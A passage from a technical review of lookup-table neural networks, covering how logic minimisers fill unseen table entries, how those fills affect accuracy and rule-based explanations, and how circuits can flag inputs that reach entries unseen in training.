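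*NeuraLUT-Assemble* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2025) replaces a large table with a tree of small ones and trains the whole tree together. Its digit network uses 5,070 physical tables and reaches 97.9% accuracy, while the one compressed with ReducedLUT uses 47,484 and reaches 95.75%. Its jet network uses 8,539 tables and reaches 75.0%, compared with 58,409 and 74.9% for ReducedLUT. The counts aren't exactly comparable, because Andronic and Constantinides counted tables at a later stage of chip design than Cassidy and colleagues did, but the ReducedLUT networks use about nine and seven times as many.

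*ConvLUT* (Andronic, Weng and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of trees to convolutional networks, whose filters may read hundreds of values at once. Each table reads at most F of these values, and a second layer combines the outputs of F tables, covering up to F² values. On small colour photographs, these networks are at least 20 percentage points more accurate than earlier lookup-table networks without convolutions, and they respond in under about 50 nanoseconds.

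Trees of small tables remove most of the reason for changing unseen entries. A table with six one-bit inputs and a one-bit output, like most of those in the NeuraLUT-Assemble digit network, fits into a single physical table whatever values it holds. Changing its unseen entries saves hardware only if software can then remove the whole table or merge it with another, so these entries can usually keep their trained values. Andronic and Constantinides regard ReducedLUT as a complement to their method, useful wherever a logical table is still larger than a physical one. Their jet network, with up to eight input bits per table, is an example.

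## What happens when new inputs land on filled entries

If a new input reaches an unseen entry and the fill matches what the trained neuron would have output, the rest of the network is unaffected. If the fill differs, every neuron that receives this output looks up a different entry in its own table. That entry may also be unseen, in which case its fill determines that neuron's output.

### How one changed output leads to others

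In the example network, x always equalled y during training. A minimiser can therefore reduce neuron a ("x and y") to a copy of x, neuron c ("x or y") to a copy of y, and the second-layer neuron to a copy of either a or c. The table below shows how each version of the network processes a new input, x = 1 and y = z = w = 0.

| First layer | Entry reached (abcd) | Second layer: trained table | Second layer: "a" | Second layer: "c" |
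|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tables | 0010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimised (a = x, c = y) | 1000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All six versions give the same outputs on the training data, but on this input three output 0 and three output 1. Minimising only the first layer changes the output, even though the second-layer table keeps its trained values, because the new a and c send the input to entry 1000, which no input could reach in the original network. When both layers are minimised and the second is reduced to "c", the two changes cancel out and the network outputs 0 again.

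The right output depends on why x and y differ. Suppose again that they are duplicate sensors. If y has failed and should read 1, the right output is 1, because the neuron fired on every training example with x = y = 1. If x has failed and should read 0, the right output is 0, so no fill can be right in both cases.

In a larger network, one change can spread widely. The digit network that Cassidy and colleagues compressed has layers of 256, 100, 100, 100 and 10 tables, and each table reads six outputs from the layer before. On average, a first-layer output feeds 2.3 tables in the second layer and has about 14 paths to the third layer and 84 to the fourth. Many changes stop along the way because a table may hold the same output at the old and new entries.

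Li and colleagues met the same problem when they converted language models into logic. A circuit that imitates one layer well can still fail in a stack, because the circuits below it send it inputs that it was never fitted on. They prove a limit on the damage. Let ε_m be the probability that layer m makes an error when its own input is correct. Then

probability of a wrong final answer ≤ ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_L.

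If the final answer is wrong, some layer made the first error, and that layer received a correct input. So if twelve layers each fail on 1% of correct inputs, at most 12% of the final answers are wrong. These failure rates have to be measured on the kind of input the circuit will receive in use, because they may be much higher on unfamiliar data.

For lookup-table networks, a similar argument gives the exact result that the choice of fills doesn't affect which inputs reach an unseen entry, only what happens to them afterwards. Given the same input, the trained network and a copy with its unseen entries refilled behave identically until the input reaches its first unseen entry, so this happens in the same layer in both. The share of new inputs that reach an unseen entry is therefore an upper limit on the share of answers that any fill can change.

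### Random fills and area-driven fills

Cassidy and colleagues tested how much the fills matter by replacing every free entry with a random value. They compared the result with the trained network and with ReducedLUT.

| | Smaller jet network | Larger jet network | Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained values | 72.525% | 74.906% | 95.760% |
| Random values in all free entries | 72.494% | 74.746% | 95.417% |
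| ReducedLUT at its highest exiguity limit | 72.525% | 74.904% | 95.750% |
| Test examples | 200,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Net correct answers lost with random values | 62 | 320 | 34 |
| Net correct answers lost with ReducedLUT | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Even random values in the unseen entries do little harm here. Either ordinary test inputs rarely reach an unseen entry, or later layers keep most of the changes from affecting the answer. Only inputs that reach an unseen entry can get a different answer, so at least 34 of the 10,000 test images (0.3%) must reach one in the digit network, though the true number could be much higher.

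ReducedLUT does even less harm, although it picks its values only to save space. Cassidy and colleagues had thought saving space might conflict with accuracy on new inputs. To explain why it doesn't, they suggest Occam's razor, the principle that a simpler explanation of the same data is more likely to hold for new data. If so, the values that make a table compressible also tend to be good guesses.

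The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two methods change different numbers of entries. The random control overwrites all the free entries, while ReducedLUT leaves many of them at their trained values. If the harm is proportional to the number of entries changed, and ReducedLUT changed only 3% of the free entries in the digit network, or about 1% in the larger jet network, then its new values would be no better than random ones. Cassidy and colleagues don't report the share it changed. Their other explanation is that the exiguity limit keeps the program away from patterns that matter to the structure of the table. Under that explanation, the benefit comes from the entries left alone, and the new values don't have to be good guesses.

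A fairer control would put random values into exactly the entries ReducedLUT changed. If accuracy then fell further than it does with ReducedLUT's values, Occam's razor would be a much better explanation.

Accuracy can also hide changes in a model's answers, because new errors and new correct answers offset each other. When Li and colleagues replaced one to three of the six layers of the language model DistilGPT2 with logic, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to between 75.2% and 75.7%, but the converted model disagreed with the original on 9% to 18% of the test tweets. Cassidy and colleagues report only accuracy, so ReducedLUT may have changed more answers than the table suggests.

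### What Occam's razor guarantees

Occam's razor has a precise version in learning theory, which Li and colleagues state for sets of rules. Before seeing any data, choose a code that writes each possible rule set as a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. Let L be the length of a rule set's string, and let N be the number of training examples, drawn independently from the same source as future inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, every rule set satisfies

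error on new inputs ≤ error on the training examples + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2N)).

With a 1,000-bit rule set, 60,000 examples and η = 0.05, the square root is 0.076. If the rules make no errors in training, we can be 95% confident that they are wrong on at most 7.6% of new inputs.

The bound works because there are few short strings, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the data by luck. For a single rule set chosen in advance, the probability that the training error is more than t below the true error is at most e^(−2Nt²). The proof allows each rule set a failure probability of η × 2^(−L), and these add up to at most η over all rule sets. Setting e^(−2Nt²) equal to η × 2^(−L) and solving for t gives the square root above.

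The bound is too weak to explain the result for the digit network. After compression with ReducedLUT, the network still uses 47,484 physical tables. Even if four bits were enough to describe each table and its wiring, the square root would be greater than 1, and an error rate can never exceed 1.

The bound is useful for small rule sets, but it limits the average error and doesn't show that any particular fill is right. The rules "a" and "c" for the example neuron have the same guarantee, although they differ on eight entries. Both can satisfy the bound because inputs from the same source as the training data should rarely reach those eight entries.

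The guarantee no longer holds if future inputs come from a different source, such as when a sensor breaks. It also requires the rules' conditions to be fixed independently of the examples. In the language models that Li and colleagues converted, the conditions come from the same training tweets as the rules, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Circuits learned from partial tables

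In the tests of ReducedLUT, new inputs may have reached few unseen entries. Learning a circuit from a partial table is a harder test, because almost every new input reaches an unseen entry. *Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Lau Neto and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest on this problem. Ten teams received 12,800 examples of each of 100 functions, which included single bits of sums, products and square roots, parts of real circuits, and comparisons between groups of images. Each circuit could use at most 5,000 AND gates, and the organisers tested it on 6,400 further examples. The table for a function with 32 input bits has 4.3 billion entries, so the training examples covered about three in every million.

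The winning team averaged 88.69%. For most functions, at least one team reached 100%, but for several, no team did much better than a coin toss. The last-place team, which used networks of randomly connected lookup tables and filled each entry by counting examples, averaged 62.40%.

The winning score overstates how well general methods fill unseen entries. The winners first tried Espresso, random lookup-table networks and random forests (groups of decision trees that vote), and all three failed on the same 20 functions. They then sorted the examples and recognised some of the functions as adders, multipliers and square roots, for which they could write standard circuits. They called this the most important method in the contest.

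Fitting the known entries without trying to generalise gives poor results. *OPTDTALS* (2024) used the program ABC to build circuits that matched the contest's training tables exactly, and found that they were very large and overfitted. Because ABC fills free entries with 0, such a circuit outputs 1 for the training examples labelled 1 and 0 for almost every other input.

### When neighbouring entries disagree

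Espresso generalises because each free entry that a growing cube takes in differs by one bit from an entry the cube already covered. In *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020) compare this with nearest-neighbour prediction, which gives a new case the same answer as the most similar known cases. According to Costamagna and De Micheli, one contest team argued that Espresso and decision trees can learn a function from a partial table only if neighbouring entries tend to have the same output.

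Parity breaks this assumption completely. Suppose that a table for the parity of four bits has a single unseen entry, and a minimiser may choose its value:

- If the right output is 0, all four neighbours hold 1. The minimiser can drop a literal from the cube of one neighbour by including the free entry, so it sets the entry to 1.
- If the right output is 1, all four neighbours hold 0. No cube can cover the free entry together with anything else in the ON-set, so covering it would take an extra cube. The minimiser leaves it at 0.

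The shortest formula is wrong both times, while random guessing would be right half the time. The contest included the parity of 16 bits, and the winning team concluded that decision trees can't learn it.

Decision diagrams did much better. After the contest, the winning team used them to learn the parity of up to 24 bits from 6,400 examples. They also tried to learn one bit of the sum of four numbers, with the inputs in a suitable order, and the result depended heavily on how readily the software merged parts of the diagram:

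| Merging rule | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|
| Skip a test only if everything on one side of it is free | about 80% |
| Merge the two sides of a test whenever no known outputs conflict | 50% |
| The same, with a threshold on how much a merger saves | about 90% |
| Merge within one level of the diagram at a time, with a threshold | more than 95% |

All four rules keep the known outputs, so they fit the training data equally well. The second rule makes every merger the data allow and does no better than chance. Rai and colleagues explain that the software merges parts that don't belong together because the examples contain too few contradictions to prevent this. For the sum of eight numbers, none of the rules does better than chance.

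Brudermueller and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour idea on networks trained with medical data. They recorded each neuron's inputs and outputs on the training data, trained a small random forest to imitate the neuron, and turned the forests into logic. For comparison, they translated each network's arithmetic directly into a circuit. The forests were more accurate in six of eight comparisons. For one network that predicts whether patients with internal bleeding need hospital treatment, accuracy was 83.28% with the forests and 70.36% with the arithmetic circuit using coarse rounding.

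In the other two comparisons, finer rounding let the arithmetic circuit match the original network's accuracy exactly. The forests did worse, with 77.65% instead of 83.28% on the bleeding data and 38.91% instead of 63.20% on a task about the survival of patients with HIV. Relearning the neurons from the entries seen in training helped only where rounding had already damaged the network. Unseen entries may have caused the drop, but the forests may also have gotten some of the seen entries wrong.

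### Treating missing entries as unknown

Costamagna and De Micheli compared methods that treat missing entries as don't-cares with methods that treat them as don't-knows. Their software builds a circuit by splitting the table on one input at a time. When one half is the exact inverse of the other, a single exclusive-or gate can replace the split. With a partial table, the software can check for an inverse only on patterns that occur in both halves.

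Such patterns are rare. When 6,400 random examples of a function with 32 inputs are split into two equal halves, the expected number of patterns that the halves share is 3,200² / 2^31, or about 0.005. A program that adds the exclusive-or gate unless it finds a contradiction will therefore add it almost every time.

The cautious version of the software adds the gate only if the halves share enough patterns to make a coincidence unlikely, and it splits on the input that carries the most information about the output. Costamagna and De Micheli compared it with two less cautious versions on the contest functions:

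| Method | Accuracy on new inputs | Average gates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious version | 81.04% | 837 |
| Adds an exclusive-or unless the data contradict it | 62.71% | 2,669 |
| Splits on the first input that allows a simplification | 76.23% | 1,455 |

All three methods reproduce the training examples. The smallest circuits were also the most accurate on new inputs, which fits Occam's razor, but the software built them by rejecting some simplifications that the data allowed. An exclusive-or gate that the data doesn't justify makes the rest of the function harder to build, so taking the convenient simplification at each step led to larger circuits overall.

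They also compared Espresso with their cautious method on one function from each of the 222 classes of four-input functions. Two functions belong to the same class if one can be turned into the other by reordering the inputs or by inverting any of the inputs or the output. They erased different numbers of entries and had each method restore them. The cautious method was more accurate overall, but the comparison gives extra weight to highly regular functions. Parity and its inverse, for example, form a class of just two functions, which counts as much as any other class even though the average class contains 295.

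The task was to separate images of the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The best circuit classified 95.73% of new images correctly, compared with 92.76% for the best earlier method of this type. Most of the improvement came from combining five circuits by majority vote. A single circuit reached 92.84%, almost the same as the earlier method, even though it classified every training image correctly and the earlier method got only 94.68% of them right.

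Reproducing every training example isn't necessarily the best strategy. On the contest functions, Costamagna and De Micheli's best circuits that reproduced every training example averaged 83.99%, compared with 88.69% for the winning team. The comparison favours the contest teams, who could also train on the 6,400 validation examples and recognise standard functions.

### Language models on unfamiliar tweets

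The new inputs in the tests so far came from the same source as the training data. Li and colleagues also tested their DistilGPT2 and BERT circuits, which sort tweets into four emotions, on a different kind of text.

The hardest part to convert was *attention*, which lets the model combine information from different words. It multiplies a number from one word by a number from another, and both depend on the input, so an engineer can't tabulate the product as if one of them were a fixed weight. The conversion works as follows:

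1. Each word or word piece has a state from a limited list. The circuit translates the states into short codes, and a table of a few hundred entries gives a score for each pair of codes.
2. The circuit selects the words whose scores are close to the highest. This replaces the fractional weights that ordinary attention gives to all words.
3. Rules of the form "if these conditions hold, move to this state" give each word its next state. The software derives these rules from the combinations that occur in the training tweets and treats all others as free.
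4. After the last layer, the conditions that hold cast votes for the four emotions.

Li and colleagues converted one layer at a time, starting from the output, and retrained the remaining layers after each step to work with the logic above them. The finished circuits classified 66.5% of test tweets correctly for DistilGPT2 and 70.0% for BERT, compared with 74.7% and 77.8% for the original models.

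They then ran each circuit on 2,000 tweets from datasets for other tasks and measured how often it gave the same answer as the original model. They made the same comparison for a *bag of words*, a much simpler model that adds up a weight for each word piece in the tweet.

| Agreement with the original model | Emotion test tweets | Tweets from other tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 circuit | 69.5% | 62.1% | 7.4 |
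| BERT circuit | 71.1% | 59.1% | 12.0 |
| Bag of words imitating DistilGPT2 | 65.3% | 42.8% | 22.5 |
| Bag of words imitating BERT | 65.0% | 46.3% | 18.7 |

The evidence doesn't justify attributing the circuits' losses to free entries. The bag of words has no lookup tables and so no free entries, but its agreement with the original models fell much further. The circuits' outputs also differed from the original models' on about 30% of familiar tweets. The circuits use a limited list of states, and the software that derives their rules tolerates noise, so it can override entries that training did reach. Li and colleagues don't report how many tweets from either group reached an unseen combination.

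A second version of the circuits selects words by learned rules instead of by comparing scores. Its agreement fell from 59.7% to 46.9% for DistilGPT2 and from 64.2% to 48.6% for BERT. Free entries might have contributed to these larger drops, since more of this version consists of rules learned from examples, but the selection method differs in other ways too.

### Isolating the unseen entries

Satrajit Chatterjee and Alan Mishchenko came close to isolating the effect of such entries in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting* (2019). Their method, *counterfactual simulation*, runs the training examples through a circuit, finds patterns that rarely occur inside it, and changes the circuit's response to them. If accuracy then falls sharply, the circuit relied on rare patterns, which suggests that it memorised individual examples. Because the method uses only training data, it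 can measure the effect of entries that a few examples reached, but changing an entry that no example reached would not affect the result.

The random control of Cassidy and colleagues isolates the unseen entries, because the trained network and the randomly filled one differ only there. They ran it only on ordinary test data, where the largest loss was about a third of a percentage point. Nobody seems to have published a test of the same two networks on data from a different source, such as digits from another collection or readings from a faulty detector, which would show how much the fills matter when inputs change.

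## What rules read from a minimised table say

A minimiser can reduce the example neuron's table to the rule "a", meaning that the neuron fires exactly when a is 1. The rule gives an output for all 16 entries, but the training data reached only six of them. The minimiser filled in the other ten with whatever outputs made the rule shortest.

The rule "c" is equally short and matches the same six entries. The two rules disagree on eight of the ten unseen entries, and neither matches the trained neuron everywhere:

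| Rule | Matches on seen entries | Matches on unseen entries | Entries where it differs from the trained neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 0110, 1001 |
| c | 6 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 0010, 0011, 0111, 1000, 1100, 1101 |

The rule "a" comes closer because the neuron gives input a twice the weight of input c. But the minimiser never receives the weights, so it may pick either rule. Someone who sees only the chosen rule can't tell that the two rules tied.

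The rule also doesn't show that training examples reached only three of the eight entries it covers: 1010, 1011 and 1110. The minimiser added the other five, which let it drop the conditions on b, c and d.

### Data, circuit or network

The rule "a" can be read as a summary of the training data, in which the neuron fired exactly when a was 1. The rules "c" and "a and c" summarise the same six entries equally well, and none of the three provides evidence about the other entries.

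The rule can also describe the circuit in use. If the engineer discards the weights and puts the filled table on the chip, "the neuron fires if a is 1" is correct for all 16 entries. A reader can then work out what the circuit will do in untested situations. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* does this with a model that predicts from US census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. It concludes from one of the rules that the model would probably do badly in South America. Editing the rules by hand also raised the model's accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%, which only works if the rules make the predictions.

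Neither reading justifies treating the rule "a" as an account of the original network, because its outputs on unseen entries come from the minimiser instead of the neuron. The same caution applies to whole models. The circuits that Li and colleagues derived from language models are about eight percentage points less accurate than the original models at classifying test tweets, so the circuits' rules can't fully explain how those models classify tweets.

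Even a rule that matched the trained neuron on every entry might not show what the neuron had learned, because the split of weight between a and c may come from random starting values.

The filled rule correctly explains to a patient why a deployed system gave a certain answer, but only the seen entries count when a doctor asks what evidence supports the rule.

### Free entries that come from knowledge

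TT-rules frees only entries that someone has a reason to consider impossible. In its developers' example, a neuron has four yes-or-no inputs about a person: whether they went to university, are married, were born in the US and were born in the UK. It fires for only one combination, which gives the rule "born in the UK, and not in the US, and not married, and did not go to university".

Nobody is born in two countries, so the developers let the minimiser set the four entries in which both birthplaces are 1 to either 0 or 1. It assigns 1 to one of them, the entry for an unmarried person who did not go to university, and can then drop "not in the US" from the rule. The shorter rule gives the same output as the trained neuron for every real person and differs only on a faulty record that lists both birthplaces.

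The developers report the total size of the rules before and after simplification:

| Dataset | Size before | Size after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 909 | 673 | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| Compas (criminal justice) | 343 | 155 | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | about 22,000 | about 15,000 | 57.4% | 56.5% |

Free entries account for only part of these reductions. The simplification also finds pairs of tables with nearly identical or nearly opposite outputs and deletes one table from each pair. The developers don't report the two effects separately. But if the combinations they freed never occur in the test data, freeing them can't have changed any prediction, so the lost accuracy must come from the deletions.

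### TT-SPARSE and the word "exact"

TT-SPARSE makes a much broader assumption, because it frees every combination of a neuron's inputs that is absent from the training data. Soegeng and colleagues measured the effect on the neurons they trained on 28 datasets:

| Inputs per neuron | Entries | Conditions, full table | Conditions, unseen entries free | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 12% |
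| 3 | 8 | 3.02 | 2.25 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 5.57 | 3.40 | 39% |
| 5 | 32 | 10.51 | 5.06 | 52% |
| 6 | 64 | 19.24 | 7.13 | 63% |

Two average six-input neurons with full tables fit within the limit of about 50 conditions that Soegeng and colleagues cite, compared with seven when the tables have free entries.

Soegeng and colleagues call their rules exact, meaning that the rules reproduce the model's output. When they describe the minimisation, however, they claim exact fidelity only "on the observed training distribution". The two statements are compatible if the filled rules replace the network, because the rules are then the model. If the network keeps running and the rules are used to explain it, the rules are exact only on combinations that occurred in training.

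The paper doesn't say whether its held-out scores come from the trained network or the minimised version. If they come from the trained network, the results combine one model's performance with another's rule length. The paper also doesn't compare scores with and without free entries, so it hasn't tested its remark that the simplification provides "regularization", meaning that it helps the model on new data.

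One of their published rules proves that the two versions can differ. It belongs to the model that estimates the probability of heart disease, and it lowers the estimate if

(maximum heart rate is at least 177.25 and oldpeak is below 2.25), or (the chest pain is atypical angina and cholesterol is below 224.88).

Oldpeak is a measurement from an exercise test. Every TT-SPARSE neuron is a threshold neuron, like the example neuron. Pick one value on each side of every cut-off, and one other type of chest pain. Let h, o, p and k be the amounts that the sum rises when the conditions on heart rate, oldpeak, chest pain and cholesterol become true, and let T be the total rise that the neuron must exceed to fire. To follow the rule, the neuron must fire when either bracket holds:

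h + o > T and p + k > T, so h + o + p + k > 2T.

It must also stay silent when only the heart rate and chest pain conditions hold, and when only the other two hold:

h + p ≤ T and o + k ≤ T, so h + o + p + k ≤ 2T.

Both can't be true, so no neuron of this kind computes the published rule for all patients. Soegeng and colleagues report that the rule matches the trained neuron on the training data, so the two must differ on some combination of values that no training patient had but a future patient could have. When the rule fires, its weight of −1.03 divides the estimated odds of heart disease by e^1.03, or about 2.8. For a patient with such a combination, the rule and the neuron would give odds that differ by this factor if the rest of the model gave the same result.

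In a separate experiment, Soegeng and colleagues tried neurons that could learn any function of their inputs. Ordinary threshold neurons did better on 24 of 27 datasets, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the threshold form. But the minimiser can give unseen entries values that don't fit that form, as it did here, so this experiment doesn't support those values.

Many of the free entries in TT-SPARSE are nevertheless harmless, because no input can reach them. The system compares each numerical feature with several thresholds and records whether the value exceeds each one. A value above 250 is also above 200, so three thresholds for one feature allow only four combinations of answers instead of eight. If a neuron reads three thresholds for one feature, two for another and one yes-or-no category, only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of its 64 entries are possible. An engineer can list the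 other 40 without looking at any data.

Soegeng and colleagues could free only those entries and keep the trained outputs in the rest, so that the rules would match the network on every valid record. Comparing the length of these rules with the published figures would show how much of the drop from 19.24 to 7.13 conditions depends on assuming that unseen combinations never occur.

### Rules under a proved constraint

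Free entries are easy to defend if their input combinations are impossible. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, make this case for explanations of single decisions. They define a *sufficient reason* as a set of input values that guarantees the decision and contains nothing superfluous. In a neuron's table, a sufficient reason for firing is a prime cube that covers the entry being explained. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "A and not B" is needlessly long, because A already implies "not B". Gorji and Rubin prove that every reason found without the constraint contains a reason found with it, so a true constraint never makes the shortest reason longer.

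They also require that a reason not depend on what the classifier does with impossible inputs. In one of their examples, a company uses a classifier to decide which computer science graduates to interview. The school's course requirements make "took knowledge representation" a sufficient reason for an interview. The classifier would reject a student who had taken that course and no other, but the school doesn't allow this combination. If the school relaxed its requirements, the reason could stop being sufficient even though nobody had changed the classifier.

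For the example neuron, a solver can prove that a = 1 with c = 0 never occurs, which frees four entries. The result lies between the full rule and the one-word rules:

| Free entries | Shortest rule | Conditions | Matches the trained neuron on reachable entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a and b, or a and c, or a and not d, or b and c and not d | 9 | 12 of 12 |
| The four unreachable ones | a, or b and c and not d | 4 | 12 of 12 |
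| All ten unseen ones | a | 1 | 11 of 12 |
| All ten unseen ones | c | 1 | 9 of 12 |

The proof lets the engineer remove five of the nine conditions without changing the neuron's output on any input to the network, as long as the tables of neurons a and c stay the same. It also removes the tie, since "c" is no longer a valid rule. To remove the last three conditions, the engineer has to assume that the training data include every case that can occur.

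Even under a proved constraint, a correct reason can mislead people about which inputs the neuron uses. If c is 0, then a must be 0 too, and the neuron stays silent. "c is 0" is therefore a sufficient reason for silence, although the neuron gives more weight to a. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives a stranger example, restated here as a majority vote among three people. Suppose the first two people always vote yes when the third votes no. Then "the third person voted no" is a sufficient reason for the motion to pass.

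In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) filter out such reasons by comparing their *coverage*, the set of possible inputs that each one explains. They discard a reason if another covers all the same inputs and more. "The third person voted no" covers one possible vote, while "the first person voted yes" covers that vote and two others, so they would discard the narrower reason. "The second person voted yes" also survives, because neither it nor "the first person voted yes" covers everything that the other does.

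If we count only seen entries, coverage doesn't break the tie between "a" and "c" either, because both cover the same three. One version of Cooper and Amgoud's method would then pick one of them arbitrarily. This gives the reader less to study but hides that the data support another rule equally well.

Ties also occur with real data. Gorji and Rubin built a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries, using 6,945 cases, and found two different reasons for one patient's prediction. One consists of the patient's age group and two clinical findings. The other replaces the age group with the condition that the patient is in neither of two other age groups, so it is longer but applies to more patients. They report both because choosing one would require a preference for short reasons or for general ones.

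Knowing more constraints can also produce more reasons to choose from. When Gorji and Rubin explained why a classifier judged a noughts-and-crosses board to be a win for X, they found 11 reasons under the constraint that no square holds both symbols. Adding the constraint that the players take turns and X starts raised the number to 46.

### Rules under a constraint inferred from data

Yu and colleagues extract the constraints from the training data, so no expert has to supply them. Their software looks for short if-then rules between features that hold in every training row, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the marital status is 'married'". It then uses these rules to shorten explanations. On the Adult data, the shortest explanation for a neural network's prediction fell from an average of 7.51 features to 3.00.

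Such constraints can be false. In an illustration with six people, Yu and colleagues use the constraint that a man whose relationship is "not in family" must be separated, which lets them drop marital status from an explanation. But only one of the six is such a man, and a man who has never married could easily break the constraint.

On held-out data, the extracted rules were about 99% accurate on average. A rule can score this highly even if it often fails when it applies, because a row counts against an if-then rule only if it meets the rule's condition and lacks the predicted value. If only 2% of rows meet the condition and the prediction is wrong for half of them, the rule is still 99% accurate. For an explanation that depends on the rule, the failure rate among rows that meet the condition matters more. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may fail on unseen inputs and suggest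 using held-out data to remove inaccurate rules.

The choice of constraints can decide whether an explanation counts as correct. Yu and colleagues checked explanations from Anchor, a popular tool that finds them by sampling. For neural networks, only 6.57% of Anchor's explanations were correct when the researchers treated every combination of features as possible, compared with 70.1% when they excluded combinations that violated the extracted constraints.

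Ignoring constraints causes errors too. Suppose someone asks what would have to change for a model to predict a high income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". One answer is to change his marital status to "married", but a married man would normally also have a different relationship entry. Yu and colleagues use constraints to get a longer answer that changes both. They found that adding constraints generally made "why not" explanations longer and "why" explanations shorter.

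An even simpler method is to check explanations directly against the dataset. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this imposes an artificial constraint that only the rows in the dataset can exist. TT-SPARSE makes a milder assumption because it applies the constraint to each neuron separately. A new patient can differ from everyone in the training data and still give each neuron a combination of inputs that it received during training.

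Explanations checked only against data can contradict each other. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A dataset without a platypus supports both explanations, but a platypus meets both conditions. The example neuron's seen entries also support two explanations, "it fired because c is 1" for one input and "it stayed silent because a is 0" for another. If x = 1 and y = z = w = 0, then c is 1 and a is 0, so both explanations apply.

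*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proposes choosing the explanations together, so that no input can match explanations for two different answers. A filled table avoids such contradictions automatically because each entry holds one output, but that output can still be wrong. For example, the rules "a" and "c" are each free of contradictions, yet they disagree on half of all entries.

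Data-based explanations are popular partly because they take little compute to find. Cooper and Amgoud show that the time to find a basic one grows only in proportion to the number of examples and the square of the number of features, while finding explanations over all possible inputs is intractable in general. This is a weak reason to use them for a neuron with six inputs, because a computer can check all 64 entries almost instantly. Proving which entries are impossible remains difficult, though in a layer that reads encoded features directly, the encoding already rules out many of them.

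### Reporting each rule with its support

Yu and colleagues provide a useful precedent for more informative rules. Their software can list the constraints that each explanation depends on. It removes the constraints one at a time and keeps only those without which the explanation fails. A reader who doubts a listed constraint then knows which explanation to distrust.

Engineers could do something similar for rules from a minimised table by reporting how many seen and unseen entries each rule covers. Neither TT-rules nor TT-SPARSE does this. For the example neuron, the report could look like this, with "unseen" counting only entries that some input can reach:

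| Rule | Output 1 | Output 0 | Differs from the trained neuron on | Equally short rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 seen, 1 unseen, 4 unreachable | 3 seen, 5 unseen | 1 reachable entry, 1 unreachable | c |
| c | 3 seen, 5 unseen | 3 seen, 1 unseen, 4 unreachable | 3 reachable entries, 3 unreachable | a |

The column for output 0 is necessary because a complete rule also determines when the neuron outputs 0. If the report covered only output 1, "a" would seem much better supported than "c", with one unseen entry instead of five. When both outputs are counted, each rule depends on guesses for the same six reachable entries. The comparison with the trained neuron also takes little compute for small tables, since the software computes all the trained outputs before it discards some.

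It would help to report how many training examples reached the seen entries. Minimisers normally delete a cube if other cubes cover all of its seen entries, so each remaining cube has at least one seen entry of its own, but only one example may have reached that entry. In the heart disease model, another rule includes the clause "cholesterol is below 167.63 and oldpeak is at least 3". A second clause covers everyone with such an oldpeak value whose chest pain is not typical angina, so the first is needed only for patients with typical angina, low cholesterol and a high oldpeak value. If the minimiser treated unseen entries as free, at least one training patient must have had all three, but the published rule doesn't show whether there was one such patient or 50.

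Counting entries becomes less useful as tables grow. In a table with n inputs, a cube with r conditions covers 2^(n−r) entries. For a TT-SPARSE neuron with six inputs, a cube with two conditions covers 16 entries, and a reader can compare that with how many of them appeared in training. For a NullaNet neuron with 100 inputs, a cube with ten conditions covers about 10^27 entries, and the 60,000 training images can have reached almost none of them. Every rule would look unsupported by that measure, so an engineer should instead report how many training images meet the cube's conditions, and how often the rule matches the trained neuron's output on held-out images that meet them.

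## Detecting unseen entries in use and choosing their values deliberately

A count of seen entries helps someone judge a rule on paper, but it doesn't help a circuit that must respond to a new input within nanoseconds. The circuit can output a flag when an input reaches an unseen entry. An engineer can also choose values for unseen entries for a purpose other than making the circuit smaller, or test the finished circuit on inputs that were not in the training data.

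### A flag for every entry

The simplest flag is one extra bit per entry, set to 1 if training never reached that entry. A table with 4,096 entries and a 4-bit output takes 16,384 bits, so the flags add 4,096 bits, or 25%. They add 50% to a table with a 2-bit output and 100% to a table with a 1-bit output. Combining the flags of all 566 tables in the digit network into a single alarm would take only about 115 more physical tables.

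If no flag is raised, every table has looked up an entry seen in training, so the circuit is guaranteed to give the same answer as the trained network, though that answer may still be wrong. This holds whatever values were chosen for the unseen entries.

The flags can easily take more logic than the free entries save. In ReducedLUT, free entries saved the equivalent of only 3% to 12% of the physical tables in the uncompressed networks. For the example neuron, free entries cut the rule from nine conditions to one, but the flag needs its own six-condition rule, "a and not c, or c and not a, or b and d". Together, the two rules are only two conditions shorter than the rule for the full table.

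Optimisation software can also delete the flag. No training example raises it, so a program that can choose any value for the flag on all other inputs may replace it with a constant 0. The method that Chang, Bertacco and colleagues describe in *Logic Synthesis and Circuit Customization Using Extensive External Don't-Cares* merges any wires that carry the same values on all recorded inputs. In the example network, x, y, a and c agree on every training example, so this method would merge them. A flag that compares a with c could then never rise, even after sensor y failed. Chang and colleagues say that their circuits are correct only on the recorded inputs. They expect multimedia applications to tolerate this, but say that others may need an output flag for inputs the circuit can't process correctly. An engineer who wants such a flag has to keep it out of the logic that the software simplifies.

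### Monitors for whole layers

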